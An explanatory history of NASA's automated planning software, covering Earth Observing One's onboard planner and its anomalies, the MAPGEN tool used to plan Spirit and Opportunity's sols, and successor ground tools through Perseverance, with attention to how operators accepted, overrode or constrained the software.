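By May 14, 2004, the software had demonstrated four abilities five times each: sending down data, taking images, filtering images and choosing new targets. It ran around the clock from January 2005.

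Chien and colleagues acknowledge in their 2006 paper that an extended mission allowed the team to take more risk than a newly launched spacecraft would have. The team varied 38 properties of the satellite and its tasks but could not test every combination, since even two values for each property would have made about 270 billion. It tested properties singly and in pairs, as Remote Agent's builders had, and added random variations. Chien (2025) writes in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the later tests of Perseverance's planner relied less on whole scenarios.

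### What went wrong

By July 2005 the team had counted about 25 anomalies in 22 months, four of which cost it images. JPL describes 14 of them, and Tran and colleagues add another. These are some of the most informative:

| Date | What failed | How the problem came to light or was contained | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2003 | The recorder's processor restarted during an image because the new software had kept an essential task from running | Fault protection switched the recorder off, erasing the software and its logs | Engineers stopped classing the task as critical |
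| April 1, 2004 | A timing bug made a successful processing step look like a failure | The executive blocked the first analysis that depended on it, and the planner removed the second | The team proposed checking more than one indicator |
| July 2004 | A mistaken rule stopped the radio from sending images down | The executive blocked the deletion of the unsent images, and operators started the transmission by hand | The team removed the rule |
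| January 31, 2005 | Operators turned on the radio for an unscheduled contact, and the planner deleted the next scheduled one | People noticed that the contact had not started | The team removed a rule about switching the radio on and off |
| February 21, 2005 | The planner repeatedly deleted every observation, and 11 images were lost | Operators noticed that no images were arriving and stopped the software | The team patched the planner |
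| June 19, 2005 | The planner opened the instrument covers without scheduling their closing | The executive closed them before turning the satellite | The team patched the planner again |

The June anomaly is the best evidence for the layered design. The planner failed at a task in the safety table, and the executive corrected the error without help from the ground.

The safety layers did not help in February, when the planner put the satellite into a state that conflicted with every future observation and so deleted them all. A schedule without images breaks no safety rule, and nothing on board was checking whether the satellite was still doing useful work. The team considered adding a program to detect and correct such a state, but decided that this would change the system too much.

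A check could also fail because its information was out of date. In August 2004, the executive commanded the recorder to stop a couple of seconds before the instruments had finished. The executive had a rule against this, but its record of the instruments' state had not yet been updated. The team fixed the problem by scheduling the command later.

Several of the errors came from unrealistic test equipment. The ground testbed had no radio transceiver, and its simulator always reported the voltage and current of one that was already on. The mistaken rule behind the July failure required those readings before the transceiver could be switched on, so it passed every test.

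Human intervention could disrupt the schedule because CASPER treated commands sent directly by operators as unexplained changes in the satellite. By the time operators switched the radio off again after a contact in January 2005, CASPER had already deleted the next contact. It did not restore that contact because too little time remained to add it safely. Chien and colleagues concluded that the software should sometimes not react to such changes.

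The team could investigate these failures partly because it had decided beforehand what the planner should report. A message of at most 248 bytes recorded the planner's latest repair and any reading that differed from its prediction. Engineers could use these records to replay the planner's decisions on the ground if they could recreate its starting conditions.

All these accounts come from the team that built the software. The team notes that many of the anomalies were minor and that it had not run the usual full set of tests because it had not originally intended the software for full-time use. None of the reported incidents damaged the satellite.

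### The people and the money

Before the mission adopted the software, scientists and engineers met weekly to choose images, and a mission planner then scheduled the activities and resolved conflicts by hand. Afterward, scientists ranked the targets, and ASPEN, the ground version of CASPER, chose the highest-ranked ones that fit. Operators uploaded these as goals, and CASPER worked out the detailed schedule on board. People still set priorities and controlled orbit adjustments, while software took over most of the schedule editing.

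By 2006 the satellite had made more than 4,000 autonomous observations since the formal tests ended (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, 2006). The software had analyzed an image and triggered another observation in just over 400 runs, so most of its work was carrying out requests from the ground.

JPL reports that the mission's yearly operating cost fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 fiscal year to $1.6 million in 2006, and credits the software with about half of that reduction. Sherwood and colleagues give the basis for the estimate:

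| Work | Yearly cost without the software | Yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and writing sequences | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Choosing observations | $1,140,000 | $720,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 |

The satellite's operations team estimated the cost of each job for the same basic service of about 100 observations a week, using actual past spending where it could. The mission then stayed within the lower budget during the first four months of the 2006 fiscal year. Both facts make the saving credible, although it excludes the cost of developing the software. Chien and colleagues say the saving was instrumental in extending the mission from 2005 to 2007.

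JPL's larger claim, that the software could be worth $113 million over five years, is much weaker. Nearly all of that sum comes from assuming that the software made the satellite's science ten times as valuable as what customers had been paying for images. The team based this tenfold figure on a more than hundredfold gain in science per megabyte sent to Earth, which came mostly from sending small summaries instead of whole images. This saves radio time, but it doesn't make a summary of a flood worth a hundred times as much as the image it came from.

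### After Remote Agent

Earth Observing One divided the work between a planner and an executive, as Remote Agent had, but used different programs. Its general software was separate from the model of the spacecraft, which proved useful when the team had to change satellites. The team had first written the package for Techsat-21 and switched when that launch became uncertain. It had to write a new model, but it reused more than 80% of the flight code and began flight tests about 18 months after the switch.

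A successor to Livingstone, Remote Agent's diagnosis program, also flew on the satellite from fall 2004 to August 2005. It could detect hardware faults but not respond to them, and it did not monitor the planner or the executive, where many of the anomalies had occurred.

No later mission in this account adopted all of Remote Agent. Its supporters had expected autonomy like Deep Space 1's to spread quickly, but Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, found that adoption had been relatively slow, even though such systems had succeeded when missions used them.

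Freed and colleagues write that a long record of use may be the best reason to trust complex software, but a new system has no such record, and managers hesitate to be the first to fly it. Research software is unlikely to meet the quality standards for flight, and software built for one mission has its first real use on that mission. They also cite a shortage of people who could write the models. Spacecraft engineers knew how the hardware behaved, but AI researchers knew the modeling languages, and the two groups needed many rounds of revision to get Remote Agent's models right. These explanations come from engineers who wanted the technology to spread, not from the managers who turned it down.

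Computing power was another obstacle. Sherwood and colleagues report that the processors on the Mars Odyssey orbiter and on Spirit and Opportunity lacked the speed and memory to run CASPER. For the rovers, the team adapted only the image analysis, to pick out pictures of clouds and dust devils worth sending to Earth, while people on the ground still planned each rover day.

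## How MAPGEN built a rover's day with its operators

An engineer called the Tactical Activity Planner used MAPGEN to plan a sol for Spirit or Opportunity. This engineer had to fit requests from many scientists and engineers into one plan that broke no flight rule and did not drain the battery.

### The planning shifts of 2004

The ground team worked while the rovers slept, between the afternoon downlink and the morning uplink. In *Choosing Mars-Time*, Bass, Wales and Shah (2004) call a solar-powered rover a dying asset, which is why the team wanted to command it every sol. About 250 people worked on Mars time, starting 39 minutes later each day. The schedule tired them. One team member was injured walking into a wall after several such shifts, and another reported falling asleep at a freeway on-ramp. Bass and colleagues note that night work has similar effects in other professions.

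*Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (Parke and Mishkin, 2005) describes a typical day from Spirit's first 85 sols. The first shift arrived at 3 p.m. Earth time to analyze the rover's latest data. The second shift started at 6 p.m., and the first shift briefed it face to face. At 7 p.m. about 66 people from both shifts met for two hours, and geologists, atmospheric scientists and others argued over what the rover should do next. The second shift then built the activity plan and took it to the approval meeting. Later it spent an hour handing its work over to a third shift, which reviewed it with fresh eyes before the commands went to Mars.

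The science meeting had only rough estimates of the energy and time available. According to Bresina and colleagues, the mission therefore encouraged scientists to request more than the rover could do, because a short list might have left it idle. The operator received this list and engineering requests, such as a test of a motor's heater. Barrett and colleagues recall that early in the mission, planning one sol's activities took up to four hours.

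### Two programs joined together

The mission required MAPGEN's builders to start from APGEN, the Activity Plan Generator, which JPL had already used for several spacecraft. APGEN displayed a plan, let people edit it, and simulated the whole plan to estimate its use of energy and other resources. It could also highlight broken flight rules but not fix them, so users edited the plan by hand and reran the check until no violations remained.

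EUROPA, the constraint planner from NASA's Ames Research Center, stored the rules that connected activities to each other and could fix a plan by searching for a schedule that satisfied them.

The APGEN program stored one exact start time for each activity, while EUROPA stored a range of possible times. MAPGEN kept both versions of the plan, and a change in either one updated the other.

Some rules applied only to a single sol. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a drive to a particular rock that must end before 13:30. Scientists might also want two measurements within ten minutes of each other, or several measurements of the sky's haziness at least half an hour apart. Nobody could write such rules into the software before landing, and APGEN's screens had no convenient place to enter them, so the builders added a separate tool, the Constraint Editor, where people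 typed these "daily constraints" each sol.

According to a 2004 announcement in SpaceNews, the project took three years and cost $3.25 million, and mission staff credited MAPGEN with a 20% to 40% increase in science. The announcement does not explain how the increase was estimated, and the software's developers made the figure public, so it is better evidence that people in the mission valued the tool than of how much extra work the rovers did.

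### Four requests and a sketch

Suppose that on one sol the rover can be active from 10:00 to 14:30 and can use up to 250 watt-hours. Scientists and engineers have made four requests, and the rules forbid any two to overlap. The scientists want the panorama to show the rover's new surroundings, so they add one daily constraint, that the drive must end before the panorama starts.

| Request | Length | Energy | Priority | Start time the operator has in mind |
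|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm measurement of a calibration target mounted on the rover | 60 min | 50 Wh | 1 | 10:00 |
| Drive | 90 min | 130 Wh | 2 | 11:00 |
| Panorama | 60 min | 60 Wh | 3 | 13:00 |
| Sky images | 30 min | 30 Wh | 4 | 12:00 |

MAPGEN kept requests that were not yet in the plan in a holding area called the hopper. Operators could arrange activities there at the times they wanted, without following the rules, and then ask the program to make the arrangement work. The sketch in the table does not work as it stands because the drive would last until 12:30 and overlap the sky images.

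The operator could give the program more or less freedom in completing the plan:

| Command | What the operator chooses | What the program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing more: the program works from the requests, constraints and priorities | Which requests to include, and when |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to add to the current plan | Where they fit |
| Place selected goals | One request and an approximate time | The nearest workable time it can find |

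"Plan all" came closest to full automation, but operators rarely used it and usually added a few requests at a time. They could also remove any activity from the plan and put it back in the hopper.

Before fitting a request into the plan, MAPGEN broke it into its component steps and added any supporting activities the model required. These included warming up motors and switching on the rover's computer, which used too much power to be left on all sol.

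The program also had to choose an order for activities that could not overlap, because a simple temporal network cannot leave the order open. It added each choice to the network as what Bresina and colleagues call an "expedient constraint". In the example, the scientists decided that the drive precedes the panorama, and the program decided that the arm work precedes the drive. EUROPA enforced both rules equally, although only the scientists' rule reflected a human preference.

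### Keeping changes small

A small request could have led MAPGEN to rearrange the whole sol, a danger Allen and Ferguson had pointed out in their evacuation planner. To avoid this, MAPGEN kept a reference schedule, which recorded where each activity had most recently been or where the operator had sketched it. When MAPGEN chose an order for the activities, it favored the one that departed least from the reference schedule. When it picked exact times to display, it chose those as close to the reference schedule as the constraints allowed.

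In the example, the program can leave the arm work, the drive and the panorama where the operator sketched them. It only has to delay the sky images by half an hour, to 12:30, so that they fit between the drive and the panorama.

After every change, the program updated the reference schedule to match the new plan. It therefore kept the operator's manual adjustments in later plans unless they broke a constraint or the operator changed them again.

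### The energy limit

The four activities now satisfy every timing rule, but APGEN's simulation shows that they need 270 watt-hours, 20 more than are available. The operator could save 30 watt-hours by returning the sky images to the hopper. Shortening the panorama by 20 minutes would save just enough energy and keep all four requests.

Based on the priorities alone, the sky images should be dropped. But the priorities don't record whether the atmospheric scientists need a midday picture for the tenth sol in a row, or whether 20 minutes of the panorama covers only flat sand. The people in the building could answer such questions, so the operator usually chose what to cut. Barrett and colleagues describe the work as deleting or shortening observations until the predicted energy use was acceptable, then moving others earlier to fill the gaps.

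MAPGEN's builders had wanted to automate more of this. Before the landing, Ai-Chang and colleagues described a search that would try repairs to a plan that exceeded its resources and carry out those that helped. A repair could even add an activity, if it freed up resources. Resource problems are harder to search than timing problems because the program has to simulate the plan again after each change to determine the effect, while a temporal network immediately gives the permitted range of times. In the 2009 account by Barrett and colleagues, people did most of the cutting.

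If the atmospheric scientists can spare their images, the operator removes them, and the plan then uses 240 watt-hours. The panorama stays at 13:00 because nothing requires it to move, although the rover could take it half an hour earlier.

### Dragging an activity

The engineers then ask for the arm work to begin at 10:30, so that the Sun has longer to warm the arm's motors. When the operator selects the arm work, the program shows that it can start anywhere between 10:00 and 11:00. A later start would leave too little time for the drive and the panorama before 14:30. The operator drags it to 10:30, and the program moves the drive to 11:30, because the arm and the wheels cannot operate at the same time. The drive now ends at 13:00, when the panorama is due to start, so the panorama does not have to move.

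Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move. Every time in the displayed range belongs to some valid schedule, so the operator can try a change and see the result without a new search.

An ordinary constrained move also preserves the order of the activities. If the operator kept dragging the arm work to the right, it would push the drive and the panorama ahead of it until the panorama reached 14:30 and none of the three could move any later. The arm work could never pass the drive, even though no flight rule requires it to go first.

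MAPGEN offered a "super-move", which temporarily lifted the orderings the program had chosen itself and kept all other rules in force. Suppose the operator uses it to move the arm work to 12:30. The drive now has to finish by then, so the program returns it to 11:00 and delays the panorama until 13:30. The last activity ends exactly at 14:30.

| Activity | Sketch | First plan | After cutting the sky images and delaying the arm work | After the super-move |
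|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm work | 10:00 | 10:00–11:00 | 10:30–11:30 | 12:30–13:30 |
| Drive | 11:00 | 11:00–12:30 | 11:30–13:00 | 11:00–12:30 |
| Sky images | 12:00 | 12:30–13:00 | In the hopper | In the hopper |
| Panorama | 13:00 | 13:00–14:00 | 13:00–14:00 | 13:30–14:30 |

In a real plan, the supporting activities would move too, and the energy needed might change with the temperature, so the operator would have to check the simulation again after each of these steps.

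### Giving up on a request

Remote Agent's planner sometimes ran out of time without producing a plan. MAPGEN had to avoid this because its operators had meetings to attend and could not wait for a long search, so its builders let it leave some activities out of the plan.

The program worked by backtracking, like Remote Agent's planner, but it tracked how much effort it put into each activity and set a limit based on the activity's priority. If the search exceeded that limit, the program rejected the activity and carried on with the rest. In their account of the method before landing, Ai-Chang and colleagues explain that proving a low-priority activity cannot fit may mean trying every possible arrangement, which takes far longer than dropping it.

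The drawback was that a rejected observation might still have fitted in an arrangement that the program never reached. Bresina and colleagues report that "plan all" nevertheless came close to the greatest possible number of observations, but that number does not reflect how much each observation was worth to the scientists. An operator who suspected that a rejected request would fit could try to place it by hand.

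### When the constraints conflict

Sometimes the program could show that a request was incompatible with the plan. Go back to the version in which the arm work comes before the drive, and suppose the panorama is still in the hopper when the scientists add a new rule: it must finish by 13:00, while the light is good. When the operator tries to insert it, the program first applies the rules attached to the panorama, before looking for a time. These rules already contradict the plan:

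1. The arm work cannot start before 10:00.
2. The arm work takes 60 minutes.
3. The drive comes after the arm work.
4. The drive takes 90 minutes.
5. The panorama comes after the drive.
6. The panorama takes 60 minutes.
7. The panorama must end by 13:00.

The three activities need 210 minutes, but only 180 are available. A set of constraints that cannot all hold is called a "nogood". MAPGEN presented a minimal one, meaning that removing any one of its constraints would remove the contradiction. This list of constraints is the negative cycle from the earlier discussion of temporal networks, written in words.

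Changing any of the seven rules would help, but rule 7 matters to the scientists, whereas rule 3 is only an ordering that the program chose. If the drive went first, it could run from 10:00 to 11:30, the panorama could follow until 12:30, and the arm work could come last. Only the program's earlier ordering decision prevents this valid plan. Bresina and colleagues say that such orderings were a common cause of conflict, because the program had chosen them before it considered the new activity's constraints.

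If the scientists had set the deadline at 12:00, no ordering would work. The drive and the panorama alone take two and a half hours, so the panorama could not end before 12:30. The program could not resolve this without changing what people had asked for, so somebody would have to shorten an activity, extend the deadline or leave the panorama for another sol.

A request could also fail later, either because the time the operator picked was impossible or because the program tried every available position and found a different conflict at each one. The second kind of failure is harder to explain because the program has to combine the separate conflicts into a single list of constraints.

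Seven constraints are easy to read, but real conflicts could involve hundreds. The program divided every activity into smaller steps, and if an activity's length contributed to the conflict, the list included every constraint that determined that length. The chain of constraints could also pass through many of the program's own ordering decisions and through activities that had little to do with the request. In 2005 MAPGEN's developers were working on ways to condense these lists. They folded the small steps back into whole activities, then merged runs of durations and daily constraints. This typically made the lists ten times shorter, though a list of 300 constraints would still have left about 30 to read.

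EUROPA also could not propagate constraints through a plan that contained a violation, and MAPGEN needed that propagation to work out how far an operator could drag an activity. MAPGEN therefore kept the plan consistent at all times. To reach a new plan, the operator had to make changes that each left the plan valid, or remove activities and put them back.

### What the rules could not express

MAPGEN's constraints were either satisfied or broken. A scientist could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for it to be as close as possible to noon. A scientist could also require three images of the atmosphere to be taken between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for wider spacing within those limits. The program treated every permitted arrangement as equally good, apart from its distance from the reference schedule. An operator who knew what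 the scientists preferred could place the reading at noon by hand, after which the program would try to keep it there.

Tightening the constraint would also work, but if the operator replaced "between 10:00 and 15:00" with "between 11:45 and 12:15", the program might reject the reading on a busy sol when 13:00 would have been acceptable. Operators could adjust the limits repeatedly until they got a good result, but Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow for the job.

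Other judgments concerned the plan as a whole. The battery might stay above its minimum all day but end with less charge than the team wanted for the next sol. A plan could also obey every rule and still be awkward for the other people who had to turn it into commands before the uplink.

The approval meeting was the main check on these judgments. The operator presented the finished plan to scientists and engineers, who criticized it and sometimes asked for small changes. The operator had to defend the plan and sign off on its validity. In the invented sol, the operator could justify the drive's start time by citing the engineers' request about the arm, but could say only that the rules allowed the arm work and the drive in either order.

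### From approved plan to commands

After a plan was approved, the team still had to convert its activities into the command sequences that the rovers ran. Barrett and colleagues describe how the team exported the approved schedule to a spreadsheet and added notes by hand, because some situations required commands that MAPGEN's model did not cover. Another program then translated the annotated schedule into a master sequence, which called the sequences for individual drives and observations, and people inspected the result. The rover never received EUROPA's flexible plan, so if a drive ended early, it could not use MAPGEN's time ranges to rearrange the rest of its day.

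This division also limited what MAPGEN's permanent enforcement of the rules could guarantee. A plan without violations obeyed the rules engineers had put into the model and the constraints people had entered that sol. It could still contain a wrong instrument setting or omit a command that was not in the model. The team needed later simulations and reviews to find these errors.

Planning became much faster with time. Bass and colleagues report that the whole daily process, designed to take 19 hours, took an average of eight by the start of the extended mission. They credit better automation, more training and growing experience. Barrett and colleagues attribute much of the speedup in activity planning to a spreadsheet. Before each shift, somebody used it to prepare a "skeleton plan" with blocks of time for driving, remote observations and communication, and adjusted the blocks until the expected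 energy balance looked acceptable. Scientists then knew roughly how much they could request, so the list that reached MAPGEN was already close to feasible. By 2009 the team often planned up to three sols of activities in less than 45 minutes, and most of the operator's work in MAPGEN had become inspection.

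## What rover operators accepted and rejected in MAPGEN

In September 2003, four months before Spirit landed, the mission held its first timed rehearsal of the planning work. The planners had half an hour to produce an activity plan with MAPGEN, and they failed. Kanna Rajan, who led the MAPGEN project at Ames, blamed a lack of training. In a 2004 profile in the magazine siliconindia, he said that his team had worked on the program until August, and that the intended users at JPL "had no idea on how to handle MAPGEN".

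### Winning a place in the mission

The mission had already rejected MAPGEN once, when Rajan's team first tried to fit it into the step that merges all requests into one plan. A panel of operations staff and scientists reviewed each version, and their comments changed what the program did. The first version covered only flight and mission rules. Scientists then asked for a way to record what would make their observations useful, which led to the Constraint Editor. In NASA's example, three images taken an hour apart to measure atmospheric changes are useless if one is missing. People found it very difficult to enter such requirements without errors or omissions, so the MAPGEN team asked human-factors specialists at Ames to design the editor.

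After the failed rehearsal, some JPL staff took training, and the mission held a "bake off" between manual and automated planning. According to Rajan, planning took four hours by hand and 30 minutes with MAPGEN.

This is weak evidence of how much time the program saved. Rajan was reporting on his own project, and he did not say how many plans the staff made, whether the same people tried both methods, or whether anyone compared the quality of the results. The saving was also hard to see at first on Mars. Barrett and colleagues recall that early in the mission, planning one sol took up to four hours even with MAPGEN. Their figure may include work the bake-off left out, such as entering constraints and negotiating over cuts, but operators had to do that work every day.

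Within two weeks of Spirit's landing, one of the computers running MAPGEN crashed. The developers found no fault in the program and suspected the compiler or the computer's setup. By then they needed a panel that included the mission manager to approve any change, and Rajan said that changing even a single character required a complete plan. Remote Agent's builders had accepted similar restrictions for a test lasting a few days, but rover operators used MAPGEN for years. Bresina and colleagues report that they often could not correct the shortcomings they saw during operations, because of change control or because the problem was too complex.

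### Whole plans and small steps

Operators avoided the "plan all" command even though it fitted in nearly as many observations as possible. They had to defend the plan at the approval meeting, and its plans lacked a structure that a person could easily explain. In early user tests, operators under time pressure had already found it too hard to analyze a plan that the program built all at once. The plans also often went against preferences that nobody had been able to put into the model or the priorities.

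Operators instead selected a few requests, had the program insert them, and checked and adjusted the result before adding more. Bresina and colleagues say that repeating this produced much the same plan as "plan all". This suggests that operators objected less to the program's choices than to receiving all of them at once. An operator who had watched the plan grow knew why it looked the way it did. Working in steps also gave operators a complete plan at almost any time, so they could stop adding requests if they ran short of time before the approval meeting.

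Operators left many routine details to the program, such as scheduling the heating of motors and instruments. According to SpaceNews, MAPGEN also set the time the rovers woke up in the morning. These jobs were tedious, and the scientists cared about them only when they interfered with an observation.

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that the ground team was still using MAPGEN every day after more than two years. By 2006 the mission's planning tools had produced nearly two thousand plans, according to *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006). These figures show that MAPGEN was reliable enough for daily work, but they are weak evidence of which parts operators liked, because the mission required them to use it.

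Over time, operators left MAPGEN fewer choices. Barrett and colleagues describe how, once the team had adopted skeleton plans, most science activities followed one another within the planned blocks of time, and software entered nearly all of the constraints that kept them in order. MAPGEN could have chosen among many more arrangements, but the team had found it faster to make the large decisions beforehand.

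### Refusals without usable reasons

Bresina and colleagues say their clearest lesson was the need for better explanations. Operators most needed to know why MAPGEN would not insert an activity at a certain time, or why it would not let them drag an activity further.

Operators found MAPGEN's lists of conflicting constraints useful in the Constraint Editor, where people had entered the constraints themselves. When operators were building or changing a plan, however, the lists were too long and complicated for them to use while busy, and in practice they learned little more than that their request did not fit. Only the developers used the lists at that stage, to find bugs. The developers thought better explanations would also have helped greatly in training.

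A plan could also contain several conflicts at once. The Constraint Editor showed the first one it found and moved to the next only after the user resolved it. The developers doubted that this was the best approach for a planner in a hurry. They considered showing the conflict that was easiest to understand, or looking for a constraint that several conflicts shared, so that one change would remove them all. But either approach would require finding all the conflicts first, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the plan.

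Operators also had questions that could not have been settled by even a perfect explanation of a conflict. They wanted to know what they would have to remove to give the arm more time or let the rover drive further, and which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole was too large. They could not get these answers directly from MAPGEN, so they had to try changes and compare the results.

### Activities that moved unexpectedly

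MAPGEN kept its adjustments to the rest of the plan small, but they could still be confusing. Aghevli and colleagues write that it can be "very disconcerting" for activities to jump around for no apparent reason, even when the planner is correcting a broken rule.

Operators wanted to limit what MAPGEN could change. For example, they might have wanted to freeze the morning while rearranging the afternoon, or to fix certain activities in place. MAPGEN had no setting for this. Operators could achieve something similar by adding constraints, but these would also restrict every later change.

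Aghevli's group drew on a 90-day study of the rover mission by specialists in human-computer interaction (HCI) at Ames. Some of those specialists make a broader criticism in *The design of efficient ground software tools* (McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera, 2006), which describes MAPGEN as sound technology "hindered by lack of attention to HCI issues". MAPGEN's builders had added an automated planner to APGEN, a tool designed for manual editing, and the specialists wanted an interface designed around the planner.

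The complaints about MAPGEN are credible, even though the critics were working on its replacement and had a professional interest in showing that interface design mattered. Aghevli's group also included people who had built MAPGEN, and Bresina and colleagues had reported many of the same complaints a year earlier. Their agreement does not show how often the problems delayed a plan.

### Plans that always had to be valid

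MAPGEN kept the plan valid after every change. A super-move briefly lifted the orderings that the program had chosen, but operators could not keep working on a plan that broke a rule. This restriction protected them from mistakes but hindered them in three situations.

The first was a rearrangement that took several steps. Someone planning on paper can break a rule temporarily while sorting out the details. In MAPGEN, an operator could swap two activities with a super-move, but the plan had to satisfy every rule again as soon as the move ended.

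The team sometimes waived a flight rule for special circumstances, and engineers sometimes found a mistake in the model. In either case, the people in charge could approve a plan that the program still treated as invalid. Aghevli and colleagues concluded that users had to be able to ignore changes the planner tried to make.

The third was a large change late in the shift. Barrett and colleagues explain that the constraints linking science activities made small changes "quite painless" because neighboring activities moved along with the one being edited. The same constraints made large changes harder. For example, moving an observation from the first sol of a three-sol plan to the second broke the constraints that held it in its original place. Operators could make such a change, but it was difficult and they had little time, so people rarely asked for it. A count of failed edits would therefore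 have missed this problem.

The developers had designed a way to switch individual rules off and on, but never had the chance to build it. Bresina and colleagues also suggested isolating the inconsistent part of a plan so that the program could still check the rest.

### Valid plans that people did not want

A plan could satisfy every constraint and still disappoint the scientists, because MAPGEN had almost no way to represent one permitted time as better than another. The developers had begun to address this by 2005. They extended the Constraint Editor to let people state preferences for an activity's start or end time, or for the gap between two activities.

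The harder problem was how to combine the preferences of different people. Suppose one group wants a spectrometer reading at noon, another wants a sky image at noon, and the rover cannot do both at once. Each group scores the possible times from 0 to 10, and the program finds two valid schedules:

| Schedule | Spectrometer score | Sky image score | Total | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
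| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

A "utilitarian" method adds the scores and chooses schedule A. A "weakest link" method compares each schedule's lower score and chooses B. A third method, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, rules out a schedule only if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, so it accepts both. Bresina and colleagues list these among the methods that researchers had shown could be computed efficiently under certain assumptions. Someone still has to choose the standard used to calculate the best schedule.

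The rover team settled such questions by negotiation. Aghevli and colleagues note that scientists could give way on one sol in exchange for more use of the rover on a later one. A score for a single sol would not reflect that trade. Better preferences in the software would have reduced manual adjustments, but the groups would still have had to negotiate.

### Where the time went

MAPGEN abandoned requests that were hard to place so that operators would not have to wait through a long search. Bresina and colleagues give no response times, so it is unclear how long operators waited.

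Early in a shift, the team only needed to know roughly how long the rover would be awake and how much power it would use. Barrett and colleagues say the team added a spreadsheet for this because using the full activity planner took unnecessary time, and they conclude that a tool's interface should be as simple as its task allows.

Moving a plan between programs also caused delays. The Constraint Editor, MAPGEN, the later sequencing tools and the scientists' tool had separate interfaces, and most transfers between them worked in only one direction. Aghevli and colleagues explain that once a plan had moved to the next tool, changes that required the previous one were hard to make. A late request could therefore be slow to carry out even if MAPGEN could reschedule in a moment.

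### Safe plans and good plans

Operators could trust that a MAPGEN plan obeyed the rules without trusting that it made the best use of the sol. They let the program enforce the rules constantly in the background, but decided themselves which observations to add, cut or move.

Operators could not turn off MAPGEN's rule enforcement, so their constant use of it is not in itself evidence of trust. The team also continued to simulate the finished command sequences and inspect them by hand, so MAPGEN was only one of several checks behind its confidence in safety. Operators also wanted to overrule the program, which shows another limit to that confidence. A program can show that a plan satisfies the rules in its model, but people have to judge whether those rules are correct and suit the rover's situation that day.

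It was harder to check whether a plan was good, because no simulation could predict whether the geologists would rather lose a panorama or a spectrometer reading. Operators had to ask them. A more accurate model of the rover would have made MAPGEN's plans safer, but it would not have made "plan all" much more useful, because MAPGEN would still have lacked information about what people wanted.

### How much science it added

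The 20% to 40% increase in science announced in SpaceNews was an estimate by mission staff that Rajan's team passed on. SpaceDaily's *NASA Develops Decision Support Software For Mars Mission* (2004) carried the same announcement on April 27, less than four months after Spirit landed. The announcement does not specify what the staff compared MAPGEN with, or whether "science" means the number of observations, the amount of data or the value of the results. The staff had no comparable record of planning these rovers' activities on Mars by hand, so their estimate probably rested on experience and judgment.

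There is no known controlled comparison in which people planned the same rover days with and without MAPGEN and scientists then judged the plans. The bake-off before landing came closest, but its published result concerns only speed. Planning later became faster, but the team was also gaining experience and changing its procedures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from MAPGEN.

To show what was at stake if MAPGEN failed for a day, Rajan also pointed out that an $820 million mission with two rovers, each planned to last 90 sols, cost about $4.5 million per rover sol. That is the average cost of a sol, not the value that MAPGEN added to one. The mission's continued use of the program is better evidence that it was worth having. That evidence is also limited, because by 2009 the scripts that built the rovers' master command sequences started from MAPGEN's schedule, so replacing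 it would have meant changing a process that worked.

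## Ground planning tools from Phoenix to Perseverance

The Ames specialists who criticized MAPGEN's interface helped design its successor, SPIFe, the Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration. It was part of Ensemble, a platform that let Ames and JPL programs work on the same copy of a plan, so operators no longer had to pass it between programs. The Phoenix lander, which reached Mars on May 25, 2008, was the first mission to use SPIFe's timeline. Curiosity's team later used a planning tool called MSLICE that drew on the same components.

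### Flagging violations instead of preventing them

MAPGEN stopped operators from dragging an activity to a time that broke a rule. SPIFe allowed the move and listed the violation, with its likely cause. Aghevli and colleagues kept EUROPA, MAPGEN's reasoning engine, but limited it to giving advice. Operators who wanted more help could choose "Fix Violations", and EUROPA would calculate new times for the activities and remove any it could not otherwise repair. SPIFe marked every activity that had changed, and operators could undo the changes.

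Operators could also waive a violation and record their reason, which stayed with the plan. *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)* (Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy, 2011) reports that teams accepted many violations. Some were one-time exceptions, but more often the model was wrong or incomplete. MAPGEN would have blocked a good plan in those cases. But a team could now overlook or wrongly waive a real violation, so safety depended more on the later reviews.

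The Phoenix project originally planned to do without EUROPA because money and time were short, automated planning seemed risky, and another program already checked much of the plan. The project eventually included EUROPA because it had become easy to add or remove. Remote Agent's planner had called other programs during its search, so engineers had to connect them all to it. In Ensemble, the other programs called EUROPA when they needed it. On Phoenix, EUROPA mostly checked and repaired time constraints, which didn't require a model of the lander.

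NASA's *Ensemble Planning Tool Used by Phoenix Science Team* describes a case in which a planner added an observation for the robotic arm team, positioned it and checked its resource use within seconds. This is a single favorable example from one of the organizations that built the tool, but late requests like this had been slow to carry out with MAPGEN's separate programs.

For Curiosity, Aghevli's group expected to automate more, including fixing flight-rule violations and working out when the rover should sleep. It also wanted to generate EUROPA's model from the mission's activity dictionary, the official description of what the rover can do. An expert had written MAPGEN's model by hand, and it often didn't match the dictionary.

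Automatic scheduling did not catch on with Curiosity's operators. According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020), science planners had to build each schedule by hand on every NASA rover mission before Mars 2020 except Spirit and Opportunity's. MSLICE has features for entering constraints, but the team uses them only occasionally (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, 2025). Curiosity's operators had the control that MAPGEN's users had wanted, but they had to do the scheduling themselves.

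### COCPIT and Copilot

Perseverance's mission plan called for each sol to be planned in five hours, starting the day the rover landed. This left little time for arranging activities by hand. The engineers divided the work between two programs. People choose activities and set limits on them in COCPIT, a web-based tool developed from the SPIFe team's software for astronauts' schedules. An automatic scheduler called Copilot then calculates a start time for each activity.

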